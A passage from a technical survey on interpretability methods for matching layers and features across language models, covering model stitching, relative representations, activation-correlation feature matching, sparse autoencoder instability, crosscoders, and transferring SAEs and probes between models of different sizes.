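where $z_k(h)$ is the detector's raw score for class $k$. They trained each detector to separate the energies of that layer's activations on ordinary photographs from those on a large set of unrelated images. They then gave it the output of the stitch on ordinary photographs. An AUROC near 0.5 means that the detector can't tell this output from the receiver's real activations.

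For stitches trained on the task, the AUROC was often close to 1, even when the joined network's accuracy was excellent. The main exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts. Stitches between a layer and itself started as the identity map, but some moved away from normal activations during training. With direct matching, stitches that gave high accuracy also produced normal-looking activations.

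This is good evidence for the mechanism in the car example. It doesn't show that abnormal activations explain every failure, because a stitch could also send $(c, c, c)$ with values that each look normal on their own. Balogh and Jelasity tested only image classifiers, and they say it is unclear how much the problem depends on the complexity of the task and the model.

They also supported direct matching by comparing it with linear probes. In one test they removed more and more directions from a layer's activations, and in another they compared all the layers of several networks. In both, they measured how consistently a similarity score falls as the difference in probe accuracy grows. Direct matching, scored by accuracy, had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 in the first test and 0.89 to 0.98 in the second. Linear CKA did about as well in the second (0.86 to 0.99) but was less consistent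 in the first (0.63 to 0.90). Both tests treat two layers as functionally alike if probes read the classes equally well from each, but this can also be true of layers with different content.

Balogh and Jelasity still see a use for task-loss matching as evidence that two layers are *not* functionally similar. If the receiver doesn't work even when the stitch can send it anything, it won't work with a more restricted stitch. But Smith and colleagues stress that a failed stitch may mean only that training didn't find a good map. Starting from the directly matched map and trying several learning rates makes this less likely.

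### Replies and remedies

Hernandez and colleagues drew a milder conclusion from their own anomaly. Smith and colleagues describe them as arguing that two representations that serve similar purposes must in some sense encode similar information. This definition is reasonable for someone who wants to reuse parts of a network, but less useful for someone moving a probe, who needs the particular information the probe reads.

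*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) criticises both ways of training a stitch. Task-loss matching is too lenient because the stitch can exploit irregularities in how the receiver makes decisions. Direct matching penalises every error in the activations, even errors that don't affect the later layers, which makes it too strict. The paper proposes a compromise, functional latent alignment, which trains the stitch to make the joined network's activations resemble the receiver's normal ones from the stitch up to the second-last layer. In the car example, this would penalise the stitch for sending $(10, 10, 10)$, because the next layers would produce unusually large values. It would penalise an error less if the next layer removed it.

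The paper also responds to the experiments by Smith and colleagues. It attributes the false matches to ordinary stitching ignoring each model's invariances, which are the changes to an input that leave the model's activations the same. Changing the background colour should barely affect the digit network's activations, and changing the digit should barely affect the colour network's. This difference is hidden when colour and digit always agree. One way to reveal it is to test the joined network on images where they disagree, such as a 3 on the background that normally goes with 7. If the network outputs "7", the sender was supplying colour.

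The same idea works for text. If a stitch joins two models through layers that seem to represent sentiment, the test set should include reviews with obvious but misleading cues, such as a positive review full of negative words.

Another check takes almost no extra computation once the directly matched map exists. It computes the map's $R^2$ separately within each class, using that class's mean as the baseline. If the sender encodes only the class, the map can predict the average activation for that class but none of the variation around it, so its $R^2$ within classes will be about zero. Random clusters would therefore fail this check even though they passed the stitching test perfectly. For a language model, the next token can serve as the class.

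Reporting both kinds of stitch is more informative than choosing one:

| Directly matched stitch | Stitch trained on the task | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | A's layer can replace B's on these inputs |
| Fails | Works | Direct matching spent its effort on directions B ignores, or the trained stitch uses a shortcut |
| Fails | Fails | No linear map found can replace B's layer |
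| Works | Fails | Training went wrong, since it could have kept the directly matched map |

The second row is the ambiguous one. A shortcut is less likely if the activations one or two layers after the stitch have a normal size and direction and the joined network also works on new kinds of input.

Computing time limits how many layer pairs anyone can test. Balogh and Jelasity computed about 22,900 stitches for the identification table alone, with networks of only 8 and 12 blocks, and their whole study took more than 1.5 years of GPU time. A single pair of language models with 32 and 80 layers has 2,560 possible stitches. It is more practical to stitch only at the layer suggested by relative depth or the similarity table, at two or three of its neighbours, and at one distant layer on each side.

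Stitches between language models also have uses other than measuring similarity. Chen and colleagues, for example, use them to move steering vectors and feature dictionaries between models. The section on carrying such tools across covers their results.

### Relative representations

One way to avoid training a stitch is to describe each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, brings together a line of work on such relative representations. The idea is that two networks may place the same inputs at different coordinates but keep the angles between them. With anchors $a_1, \dots, a_k$, and with $h(x)$ as the activation for input $x$, the relative representation is

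$$r(x) = \big(\cos(h(x), h(a_1)),\; \dots,\; \cos(h(x), h(a_k))\big)$$

Suppose that in model A an input has the activation $(3, 4)$ and two anchors have the activations $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The input's cosines with the anchors are 0.6 and 0.8. Model B has the same arrangement, rotated by 90 degrees and doubled in size, so the input is at $(-8, 6)$ and the anchors are at $(0, 2)$ and $(-2, 0)$. The cosines are again 0.6 and 0.8, so $r(x)$ is the same in both models even though the activations differ. The two models can also have different widths, because the length of $r(x)$ depends only on the number of anchors.

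This doesn't let one join two ordinary language models directly. B's later layers take a residual stream as input, not a list of cosines, so either they must be trained to use relative representations or the representations must be converted back. Maiorca's thesis includes methods for converting them back. In the example, this means finding the vector in B whose cosines with the anchors are 0.6 and 0.8. The solution, $(-0.8, 0.6)$, has the right direction, but the original length is lost. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, recovering the direction exactly requires at least 4,096 linearly independent anchors. The method then needs paired inputs, as least squares does, but far fewer than ten per dimension.

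Relative representations also depend on the two layers having similar geometry. In the first section's example, the layers are $(10f, q)$ in A and $(f, 10q)$ in B. If the input is a French question and the anchor is a French statement, the cosine between them is 0.995 in A but 0.10 in B. A linear stitch would join these layers perfectly, but relative representations would not. Subtracting the mean first also helps, as it does with mutual k-NN.

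### Using the vocabulary as a bridge

Two language models with the same vocabulary each have an embedding vector for every token. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) uses this correspondence to compare and join models without running paired inputs.

The researchers first compared the weights of BERT models that differed only in their random seeds. They multiplied each layer's weight vectors by the model's embedding matrix, which gives every vector a score for each token in the vocabulary. For each pair of layers, they averaged the absolute correlations between the two models' vectors, then used an algorithm to find the best one-to-one matching of layers. Layers mostly matched the layer with the same number. When the researchers compared the weights without multiplying by the embedding matrix, the matches looked random. This comparison is a useful check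 because it doesn't depend on a choice of texts, but the models all had the same depth.

The second experiment did join models of different depth. The sender was GPT-2 medium, with 24 layers, and the receiver was GPT-2 base, with 12. Dar and colleagues had trained the last three layers of GPT-2 base to decide whether a film review was positive or negative, and the sender had no such training. Write $E_A$ and $E_B$ for the two embedding matrices, with one column per token. The stitch is

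$$T(h) = h\, E_A\, E_B^{+}$$

No part of the map from A to B is learned from reviews. The product $h E_A$ gives a score for each token, and the pseudoinverse $E_B^{+}$ finds the vector in B that comes closest to giving the same scores.

Dar and colleagues sent activations from different layers of GPT-2 medium into the three trained layers. In 3 of 11 runs with different random seeds, accuracy reached about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy in the other eight runs was not clearly better than guessing.

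The successful stitches came from the sender's top layers. The receiver's last three layers start at 75% of its depth, so matching by relative depth would pick layer 18 of the sender, and last-$n$ matching would pick layer 21. But this result doesn't show which rule is better, because the vocabulary map works best on late layers. It treats an activation as a set of token scores, which is what the model computes from its activations at the output. The task is also a two-way choice, so the sender only had to pass on a rough positive or negative signal. Fitting an affine stitch at the same layers would show how much of the failure came from the vocabulary map and how much from the layers.

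## Matching individual features across models

A low stitching penalty shows that model B can use the output of model A's layer, but as the car example showed, the two layers may still contain different features. We can compare their content directly by looking for individual features that respond to the same inputs in both models. If most features at one layer of A have their closest matches at a particular layer of B, the two layers probably correspond, and the list of pairs shows which features were matched.

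### Pairing features by when they fire

The features can be the individual neurons of each MLP or the entries of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers usually pair them by activation correlation:

1. Run the same texts through both models and record the strength of every feature on every token.
2. Correlate each feature of A with each feature of B across the tokens.
3. For each feature of A, keep the feature of B with the highest correlation.
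4. Repeat the search on data where no real match is possible, and drop pairs that score no higher than these.
5. Count which layers of B the remaining partners come from.

If $a_{ti}$ is the strength of A's feature $i$ on token $t$, and $b_{tj}$ is the strength of B's feature $j$, the correlation and the best score are

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t (a_{ti} - \bar{a}_i)(b_{tj} - \bar{b}_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_{ti} - \bar{a}_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (b_{tj} - \bar{b}_j)^2}}, \qquad s_i = \max_j r_{ij}$$

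The correlation depends only on when the features fire and how strongly, so the models can have different widths and unrelated coordinates. The search isn't symmetric, because the best match for a feature in model A may correlate better with another feature in A. A stricter method keeps only pairs in which each feature is the other's best match.

If the models split text into tokens differently, one option is to pair only the tokens that end at the same character, as when fitting a linear map. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) used a similar method to align 992 of 1,000 texts for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

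### How high the best correlation is by chance

Taking the best of thousands of candidates raises the score even when nothing matches, most of all for features that rarely fire. Suppose the test uses 30,000 tokens, and a feature of A fires on two of them with equal strength. B has 32,768 features, and each also fires with equal strength on two random tokens. A candidate that shares one token with A's feature has a correlation of about 0.5 with it. Each candidate has only a 1 in 7,500 chance of this, but among 32,768 candidates we expect about four, and the chance of at least one is 99%, so nearly every such feature would seem to have a partner.

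More text reduces the problem. With a million tokens, each of these features would fire about 67 times. The best unrelated candidate would usually share only one or two of those tokens, giving a correlation of 0.03 or less. Leaving out features that fire only a few times in the sample also helps.

One can measure the chance level by using the same shuffle as Gröger and colleagues and repeating the whole search, including taking the maximum, after each shuffle.

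*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter baseline for neurons. The researchers compared five GPT-2 models trained from different starting weights. They replaced the neurons in each layer of the second model with random mixtures of those neurons, and searched again. The mixtures contain the same information, so a neuron that matches a real neuron much better than any mixture must have a counterpart in the other model's individual neurons. The excess correlation of neuron $i$, averaged over the other models $m$, is

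$$\text{excess}_i = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} \left( \max_j r_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \tilde{r}_{ij}^{\,m} \right)$$

where $\tilde{r}$ is the correlation with a mixture. In one GPT-2 medium model, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or 1.3%, had an excess above 0.5. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principle sets this threshold. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) later applied the same test and threshold to GPT-2 small at several stages of training.

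The small number of matches between such similar models suggests that individual neurons are poor units for comparison. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, and another model may group those things differently. More recent studies therefore compare SAE features instead.

### From feature pairs to a layer match

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer, with Mamba-130M, a 24-layer model that has no attention and instead carries information from token to token in a running state. Both models learned from the same text and split it into the same tokens. Their individual neurons showed almost no similarity.

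The researchers then trained an SAE with 24,576 features after every layer of both models. For each Pythia feature, they searched all 589,824 Mamba features for the highest correlation over a million tokens of web text. They ran the same search on another Pythia model and on new SAEs for the original one:

| Where they searched for partners of Pythia-160M's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
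| Mamba-130M | 0.74 |
| Pythia-160M trained with a different random seed | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia-160M, with newly trained SAEs | 0.81 |

The last row is a practical ceiling, because features from the same activations should match if SAE training were perfectly repeatable. Its shortfall from a perfect score is about three quarters of Mamba's. Retraining the language model lowers the score by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by 0.02 more. None of these searches used shuffled texts as a control for chance matches, but with a million tokens, chance should matter only for very rare features.

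The feature pairs also give a match between layers. Let $C(l, m)$ be the fraction of features at layer $l$ of A whose best partner is at layer $m$ of B. The assignment rules for similarity matrices also apply to $C$. For example, if 40% of the partners for layer $l$ are at layer 11, 35% at layer 12 and 25% at layer 13, the best match for layer $l$ is a band centred on layer 12.

Wang and colleagues found that a feature at layer $l$ of Pythia usually matches one near layer $2l$ of Mamba, as relative depth predicts. Last-$n$ matching would pair layer 6 with layer 18 instead of layer 12. This is good evidence against last-$n$ matching for these two models, but less clear evidence for relative depth in general, because matching by the amount of computation done so far would also pair layer $l$ with layer $2l$. The models are about the same size, so each Mamba layer has roughly half as many parameters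 as a Pythia layer.

Searching from Mamba to Pythia gave a slightly different pattern. Mamba's first five layers mostly matched Pythia's first two, especially the first, and its first seven matched Pythia's first three. Wang and colleagues describe this as one layer more than proportional scaling would suggest, and attribute it to Mamba using a larger share of its layers for simple features. A match should therefore include searches in both directions, and if the results differ, that is a reason to widen the band.

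### Why simple features match best

More than 30% of Pythia's features had a Mamba partner with a correlation above 0.95. But Wang and colleagues found that features with correlations close to 1 usually respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. More complex features mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Two features may respond to the same theme but fire most strongly on different examples, which lowers their correlation. Features with correlations below 0.2 mostly had no clear meaning. GPT-4o's complexity ratings supported this pattern.

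A match between two single-token features is weak evidence about which layers correspond, because both models receive the tokens as input and the residual stream can carry a token's identity through many layers. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, cite earlier work that found interpretable SAE features, mostly for specific tokens, even in transformers with random weights. Two models could therefore share many such features without having learned the same computation.

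Wang and colleagues respond by subtracting each feature's score with the retrained Pythia from its score with Mamba. A simple feature scores high in both searches, so subtracting removes much of the effect of simplicity. The difference was near zero for more than 60% of features and between −0.22 and 0.14 for 90%. This supports their claim that changing the architecture has little effect, but the subtraction doesn't remove token features from the layer counts.

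Another possible control is to correlate each feature with a signal that is 1 on the token that activates it most and 0 elsewhere. If this signal correlates with the feature almost as strongly as the feature's partner does, the pair can be left out of $C(l, m)$. If the diagonal remains without these pairs, it is much better evidence that the layers correspond.

Architecture can also shift the token position at which a feature appears. In tests where Mamba had to continue a repeated sequence, it stored information about a token in its running state at the next token's position. Wang and colleagues did not show that SAE features have the same delay, but when one model has no attention, it is easy to check for one by correlating features one token apart.

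### The arrangement of matched features

Lan and colleagues asked whether matched features also have similar positions relative to one another. They paired SAE features by activation correlation, then removed pairs that responded mainly to tokens such as spaces, punctuation and padding. They kept a remaining pair only if its two features shared at least one keyword among the tokens that activated them most. For the main results, each feature could belong to only one pair.

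They then put the decoder vectors of paired features in matching rows of two matrices and compared the matrices using SVCCA. Each row is a feature, rather than an input as in the whole-layer comparisons. The baseline keeps the same features but pairs them at random.

| Models | Layers compared, counting from 0 | SVCCA, matched pairs | SVCCA, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B | 11 and 21 | 0.70 | 0.009 |
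| Gemma 1 2B and its instruction-tuned version | 12 and 12 | 0.84 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B | 25 and 25 | 0.30 | – |

Lan and colleagues give layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of the 9B model as an example of a pair with a high score. For layer 11, relative depth predicts layer 18 of the larger model and last-$n$ predicts layer 27. Layer 21 is closer to the relative depth prediction, but the pair is only an example, so it may not be the best match. In the comparison of 6-layer Pythia-70m with 12-layer Pythia-160m, layers 2 and 3 of the smaller model best matched layers 4 to 7 of the larger one. This fits relative depth, although the range of matching layers is wide.

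Apart from the first layer, almost every pair of layers in the Pythia comparison scored higher than random pairs at the 0.01 level, so passing this test doesn't identify a matching layer. Middle layers also tend to score well with other middle layers, so the highest score in the table may only show where both models have the most comparable features. Comparing scores within a layer's row is a better way to find its match.

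The results also cover only part of each dictionary, because filtering usually left about 20% of the pairs, and 7% in the Llama comparison. When Lan and colleagues used their own SAEs, trained on 100 million tokens instead of around 8 billion, 2% to 4% remained. They conclude that models share similar subspaces, not that their whole feature spaces match.

The similarity score also depends on the measure. The same pair of Gemma layers scored only 0.195 on representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances between features, though this was still far above the random score of 0.0004. Stretching does not affect SVCCA scores, so related features may lie along corresponding directions in the two models but at quite different distances.

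Some concepts matched better than others. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, 24 features for emotions scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairs. Between layer 12 of Gemma 1 2B and layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B, 21 features for countries scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 for random pairs, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). A good overall match therefore doesn't guarantee that the features a particular probe uses will match.

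### When two dictionaries differ

An SAE may lack a feature even when the model has it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. The SAEs differed only in their random starting weights.

The researchers found the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per SAE, 30% were shared. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia MLP, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others, and many of these had a clear meaning.

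So if a feature of A has no partner in B's dictionary, this is weak evidence that B lacks it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations but not a complete list of the features a model uses. Lan and colleagues accept that SAEs learn different features but argue that the spaces these features span can be similar.

The instability also depends on how the SAEs are set up and trained. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs with smaller dictionaries, fewer active features and longer training. SAEs that penalise the total strength of their features were more stable than those that keep only the $k$ strongest. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of penalty and allowed several features to share a partner, which may help explain their high score for retrained SAEs.

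A second SAE trained on A gives a baseline for how many matches to expect between two SAEs on the same layer. Suppose 42% of A's features have a partner in the second SAE and 35% have one in B. The match rate with B is then 83% of the baseline, a better result than 35% suggests on its own.

#### One feature split into several

Dictionary size also affects the matches, because a larger SAE often replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. Suppose A has a feature for animals that fires equally on 100 tokens in a large sample. B has four features, for birds, fish, insects and mammals, which each fire on a different 25 of those tokens. Each one's correlation with the animal feature is about $25/\sqrt{100 \times 25} = 0.5$, but their sum matches it perfectly. With $k$ equal parts, the best single correlation is about $1/\sqrt{k}$.

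Using SAEs with similar sizes and similar numbers of active features reduces this problem. Predicting each feature of A from a small group of B's features, then testing the prediction on new text, also helps. In this example, the prediction would be perfect.

In a related problem, called absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. A feature for words beginning with L may not activate on "lion" because the dictionary has a separate feature for that word. Paulo and Belrose found no sign that absorption caused the differences between their SAEs, but noted that their test was designed for the residual stream rather than for MLPs.

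### Matching features by their weights

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, match features between layers of one model without running any text. Their method, SAE Match, looks for a one-to-one matching $\pi$ that brings the decoder vectors of the two layers as close together as possible:

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_i \left\lVert \theta_i^{(l)} W_{d,i}^{(l)} - \theta_{\pi(i)}^{(m)} W_{d,\pi(i)}^{(m)} \right\rVert^2$$

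Here $\theta_i$ is the threshold that feature $i$ must exceed to fire. Multiplying the decoder vectors by these thresholds accounts for activations growing with depth. This gave better matches in Gemma 2 than using the vectors alone.

The method worked poorly in early layers. Before about layer 10, a language model that compared descriptions of the matched features judged almost none to have the same meaning. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in how many features the early SAEs activate.

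Paulo and Belrose raise the more basic concern that the good results probably depend on a shared random seed. They learned from the developers that these SAEs all started from the same seed. Features at two layers could therefore have similar weights partly because they started out similar. Repeating the test with different seeds would show how much the method relies on a shared one.

Two separately trained models don't share coordinates, so comparing their decoder vectors first requires a map between the two spaces, fitted on paired activations, as in the transfer of a whole SAE to another model. Matching features by activation correlation doesn't require this step.

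#### The claim that features differ only by a rotation

*Features of SAEs are universal*, a 2026 forum post by an independent researcher, claims that models trained from different seeds learn the same features up to an unknown random rotation. The accompanying preprint, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), describes tests on nine training runs of Pythia-70m, which has a 512-dimensional residual stream. An SAE from one run had negative explained variance on the activations of another at every internal layer from the second block onwards. After a Procrustes rotation, explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

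We would expect the SAE to fail without a rotation, since the coordinates are arbitrary. Its recovery with a rotation is a useful result if others can reproduce it, but it is weak evidence that individual features match. The post also reports that the SAE explains 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise that has the right mean and covariance. A rotation that aligned only the main directions of variation might therefore score well even if the models had different features. Checking whether the same SAE features fire on the same tokens after the rotation would be more convincing.

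Another reported number is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Before any rotation was applied, the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder vector and its closest match in the other run's SAE was 0.91 to 0.93. If the two sets of features differed by a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best similarity would be about 0.2, even with a million candidates. The SAEs may have shared starting weights and stayed close to them, which would be the same problem as with SAE Match. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the high cosines shouldn't count as evidence for shared features.

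The evidence that the rotation is random is also weaker than it looks. The rotation's average distance from the identity matrix was 31.99, close to the 32.00 expected for a random rotation, but any rotation whose diagonal entries sum to zero has a distance of exactly 32. The researcher also found that the rotation's angles followed the distribution for random rotations and that the rotation was not close to a reordering of coordinates. These checks rule out some structured rotations but not all of them.

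All the tests compared networks of the same design at the same layer, so the post gives no evidence about which layers correspond in models of different depth. The post also says the claim is untested on models with 10 billion or more parameters.

### One dictionary for both models

A crosscoder avoids having to match two dictionaries by training a single one on both models. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. For paired activations $x^A$ and $x^B$, the crosscoder computes one set of feature strengths and rebuilds each activation with a separate decoder:

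$$f = \sigma\left(x^A W_e^A + x^B W_e^B + b_e\right), \qquad \hat{x}^A = f W_d^A + b_d^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = f W_d^B + b_d^B$$

The original loss adds the two reconstruction errors and a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x^A - \hat{x}^A \rVert^2 + \lVert x^B - \hat{x}^B \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left( \lVert W_{d,i}^A \rVert + \lVert W_{d,i}^B \rVert \right)$$

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) explains that the penalty pushes a feature's decoder vector towards zero in any model that doesn't share the feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead limit the number of active features to an average of 200 per token, so their loss needs no such penalty. The loss consists of the two reconstruction errors and a small term that revives features that have stopped firing.

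The relative decoder norm shows which model a feature belongs to:

$$R_i^A = \frac{\lVert W_{d,i}^A \rVert}{\lVert W_{d,i}^A \rVert + \lVert W_{d,i}^B \rVert}$$

A value of $R_i^A$ near 0.5 means both models use the feature, and a value near 1 means only A does. For example, if the decoder norms are 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, $R_i^A$ is 0.9. The two models' activations need similar typical lengths before training, because otherwise the ratio partly reflects their difference in scale.

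#### Finding features that only one model has

Standard crosscoders favour shared features because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations lowers the loss more. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, and the 500 most specific to Qwen averaged 0.17.

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports a similar problem for two separately trained models, one of them a mixture of experts (a network that uses only some of its weights for each token). It classed 18,940 features with relative norms between 0.3 and 0.7 as shared. It also concludes that the standard loss overestimates how much models share when their activations differ substantially.

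Jiralerspong and Bricken address this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. In their main runs, 5% of the 131,072 features could rebuild only A's activations, 5% only B's, and the other 90% both. On artificial data with known features, this method found more of the features unique to one model but also produced more false positives.

On the real models, most of the features in the reserved parts did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. A Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all five runs, which used different seeds or reserved shares. A Llama feature for American exceptionalism appeared in four, and narrower pro-China features appeared in two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that a feature specific to Qwen shows only that Llama has no corresponding direction at the layer they examined, and that Llama may still have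 learned the concept.

#### Testing the layer pair

The choice of layers can make a shared feature look specific to one model. In their second comparison, Jiralerspong and Bricken paired layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B, which has 24 layers, with layer 16 of a DeepSeek version of Qwen3 8B, which has 36. Matching by relative depth would give layer 18. If a feature is present at layer 12 of GPT-OSS but forms only at layer 20 of the DeepSeek model, the crosscoder would class it as specific to GPT-OSS.

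Because researchers usually choose the layer pair before training, a single crosscoder doesn't test whether the layers correspond. A test would keep A's layer fixed and train a separate crosscoder for each of five layers in B, namely the predicted layer, its two neighbours and a distant layer on each side. Each crosscoder took Jiralerspong and Bricken about 24 hours to train on one H100 GPU, so five would take about five days on one GPU, plus the time to collect activations. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would show whether differences between layers are larger than differences between runs.

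To compare the layer pairs, one can give the encoder only B's activations and measure how well the decoder reconstructs A's. This is more informative than counting shared features, because early layers may share many token features. A standard crosscoder may do badly on this test because it was trained with both inputs.

Universal SAEs, which Thasarathan and colleagues introduced in 2025, match features across models during training. They encode one model's activations at a time and decode the result into the activations of every model. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors for all the models, including those whose activations the encoder didn't receive. A feature is shared if it fires on the same inputs no matter which model's activations are encoded. The researcher still has to choose a layer for each model, so testing the layer match means trying several layers.

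Crosscoders can also read several layers of one model at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one with a single set of features and a separate decoder for each layer. In principle, training such a crosscoder on two models together would give every feature a decoder norm at each layer of both. If a feature's norm, adjusted for the typical activation length at each layer, peaked at layer 12 of model A and layer 19 of model B, that would be evidence for pairing those layers, which would not have to be chosen beforehand. The crosscoder would have to reconstruct many more activations at once, so it would be sensible to try this first on two small models.

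## Carrying probes, steering vectors and feature dictionaries to a model of another size

A crosscoder needs a new dictionary, but a researcher who already has a probe, a steering vector or an SAE for one model may prefer to translate it. Chen and colleagues tried this with all three, using the layer pairs for which relative depth was off by one or two layers. They later published the work at NeurIPS as *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025). They described the representation spaces of small and large models as "similar" in the preprint's abstract and "highly similar" in the published one. The detailed results fit "similar" better.

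### Two maps trained together

Let A be the small model, with width $d_A$, and B the large one, with width $d_B$. Chen and colleagues fit one affine map up and one down:

$$T_\uparrow(h_A) = h_A P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(h_B) = h_B P_\downarrow + b_\downarrow$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the two models' activations for the same token, the loss has four terms, each a mean squared error (MSE):

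$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(T_\uparrow(a), b) + \text{MSE}(T_\downarrow(b), a) + \alpha\,\text{MSE}(T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(a)), a) + \alpha\,\text{MSE}(T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(b)), b)$$

The first two terms are direct matching in each direction. The last two form an inversion penalty, which pushes each map to undo the other. After trying several values, the researchers set $\alpha = 1$. They trained the maps on 180,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens (128 for Gemma) and left out special tokens, such as the markers that separate turns in a chat.

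To test the maps, they joined the models and measured the next-token loss, where lower is better. The last two columns show round trips, in which they map an activation to the other model's space and back.

| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small | Small, up and back | Large, down and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70m and 160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 | 3.29 |
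| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 | 2.66 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the joined models perform close to the originals, and that the weaker model limits them. This conclusion fits the small-to-large GPT-2 model, which scores 3.08 against 3.07 for the small model alone. In the other two pairs, the small-to-large model does clearly worse than the small model. For Gemma, perplexity rises from 12.4 to 26.6, so the large model's late layers predict worse from the translated activations than the small model's late layers do from the untranslated ones. Feeding the large model's activations into the small one also gives a higher loss than the small model alone in all three pairs.

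Training the maps on the prediction task would probably reduce these losses, but it would also allow the shortcuts that make stitching layers trained this way hard to interpret.

The round trips look much better but are weaker evidence. A linear map into a wider space can keep all of A's directions distinct, and another map can then undo it exactly, even if B couldn't use the vectors in between. The low loss for "up and back" therefore shows mainly that the inversion penalty worked. "Down and back" is more informative because it passes B's activations through A's narrower stream. It raises the loss by 0.15 for Pythia, 0.04 for GPT-2 and 0.30 for Gemma, so most of what B's late layers use fits into that many dimensions.

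### Turning one SAE into another

An SAE trained on A can process an activation from B if we map the activation down, apply the SAE and map the result back up. With $W_e$, $b_e$, $W_d$ and $b_d$ as the SAE's encoder and decoder weights, the result is

$$\hat{h}_B = \Big(\sigma\big((h_B P_\downarrow + b_\downarrow) W_e + b_e\big) W_d + b_d\Big) P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives

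$$\hat{h}_B = \sigma\big(h_B\, [P_\downarrow W_e] + [b_\downarrow W_e + b_e]\big)\,[W_d P_\uparrow] + [b_d P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow]$$

This is an ordinary SAE for B, with the four expressions in square brackets as its weights. Model A is no longer needed once these weights have been computed. The two matrices change the directions that the features detect and add back, and the constants only shift the point from which the SAE measures them.

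The new dictionary can use only part of B's stream. The matrix $P_\downarrow$ has $d_B$ rows and $d_A$ columns, so its rank (the number of independent directions it can carry) is at most $d_A$, and multiplying it by another matrix can't raise that rank. The same argument applies to $W_d P_\uparrow$, so the features detect and add back directions in spaces of at most $d_A$ dimensions, however many features there are. For Gemma, $d_A$ is 2,304 and $d_B$ is 3,584, so B's activations can change along 1,280 dimensions without affecting any feature.

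The table compares each original SAE on the small model with its transferred version on the large one. Unexplained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE does not reconstruct. Added loss is the rise in next-token loss when the SAE's output replaces the real activation.

| Models | Unexplained variance, original | Unexplained variance, transferred | Added loss, original | Added loss, transferred |
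|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70m to 160m | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Chen and colleagues offer the rank limit as a partial explanation for the poorer results. The "down and back" round trip gives a rough check of how much it explains, because it passes through the same narrow space without an SAE. The round trip added 0.30 to Gemma's loss, and the original SAE adds 0.50. Their sum, 0.80, is close to the 0.85 for the transferred SAE. For Pythia and GPT-2, the sums are only 0.51 and 0.12, far below the 2.16 and 0.96 for the transferred SAEs. Losses don't have to add up this neatly, but the gaps suggest that something else goes wrong in those two pairs, perhaps because the SAE receives translated activations that differ from the ones it was trained to rebuild.

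#### A starting point for training

The transferred SAEs are too inaccurate to replace ones trained on B, but they save compute as a starting point. On Pythia-160m, an SAE that started from the transferred weights reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% fewer operations than one started from random weights. This count includes the operations for fitting the maps, which are about 1% of those in a full SAE training run. Results on GPT-2 were similar.

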